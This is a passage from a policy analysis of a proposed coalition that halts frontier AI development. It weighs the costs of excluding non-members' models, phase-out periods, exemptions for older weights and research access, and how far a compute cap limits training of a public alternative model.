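The coalition could also break up if the cost of excluding outsiders' AI grows. In the earlier example of ten states, doing without one outsider's AI costs a member 0.2 units. A coalition of seven holds together only while that cost stays below a third of a unit, so if it grew by 30% a year, members would gain by leaving within two years. A coalition of nine would hold together at a cost of up to 3 units, because its members would be doing without only one supplier and a member that left would lose access to eight markets.

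The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, the gap might widen more slowly if the United States halted, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy.

### Ways to lower the cost

A phase-out period would give companies time to switch. DoorDash expected to need up to six months to replace one embedded model, but told the committees that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. If other companies are similar, a coalition could ban new uses at once and allow a year for existing ones. But this is one company's estimate, and a hospital or bank that has to retest its systems may need longer. During the phase-out, companies should be able to keep the version they have but not install a newer one. Otherwise they would become more dependent on Larch when they are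 supposed to be leaving it.

The coalition could also exempt foreign model weights published before the agreement, just as the MIRI draft lets members keep using their own older models. Airbnb could then keep using Qwen. The exemption would prevent most of the disruption on the first day, and the coalition would lose little leverage because Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing. It would become less useful as those models aged.

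Licensing inspected models from outside the coalition would let members' firms keep cheap translators and other small tools that they might otherwise have to replace. But the gap between the most capable models available inside the coalition and those available outside it would still grow.

Research exemptions are harder to limit. Government testers need foreign models to learn what non-members can do, and a few secure laboratories could run them under supervision, with logs and a ban on sharing weights or training data. Universities and drug companies would soon ask for the same access, because lawful models would fall furthest behind in science. Granting it widely would put the most capable foreign models back into use in the coalition and give thousands of people a chance to copy them.

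A public alternative is the most useful remedy, but most of the work has to come before the halt. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP a new model of that size could train on only

10²⁴ / (6 × 55 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹² tokens

or about a fifth of what DeepSeek-V3 saw. Once the agreement was in force, members could pay to host, secure and adapt the models they had, but they could not train a full successor. A middle-powers coalition that signed today would be relying on something like Mistral Large 4 for years.
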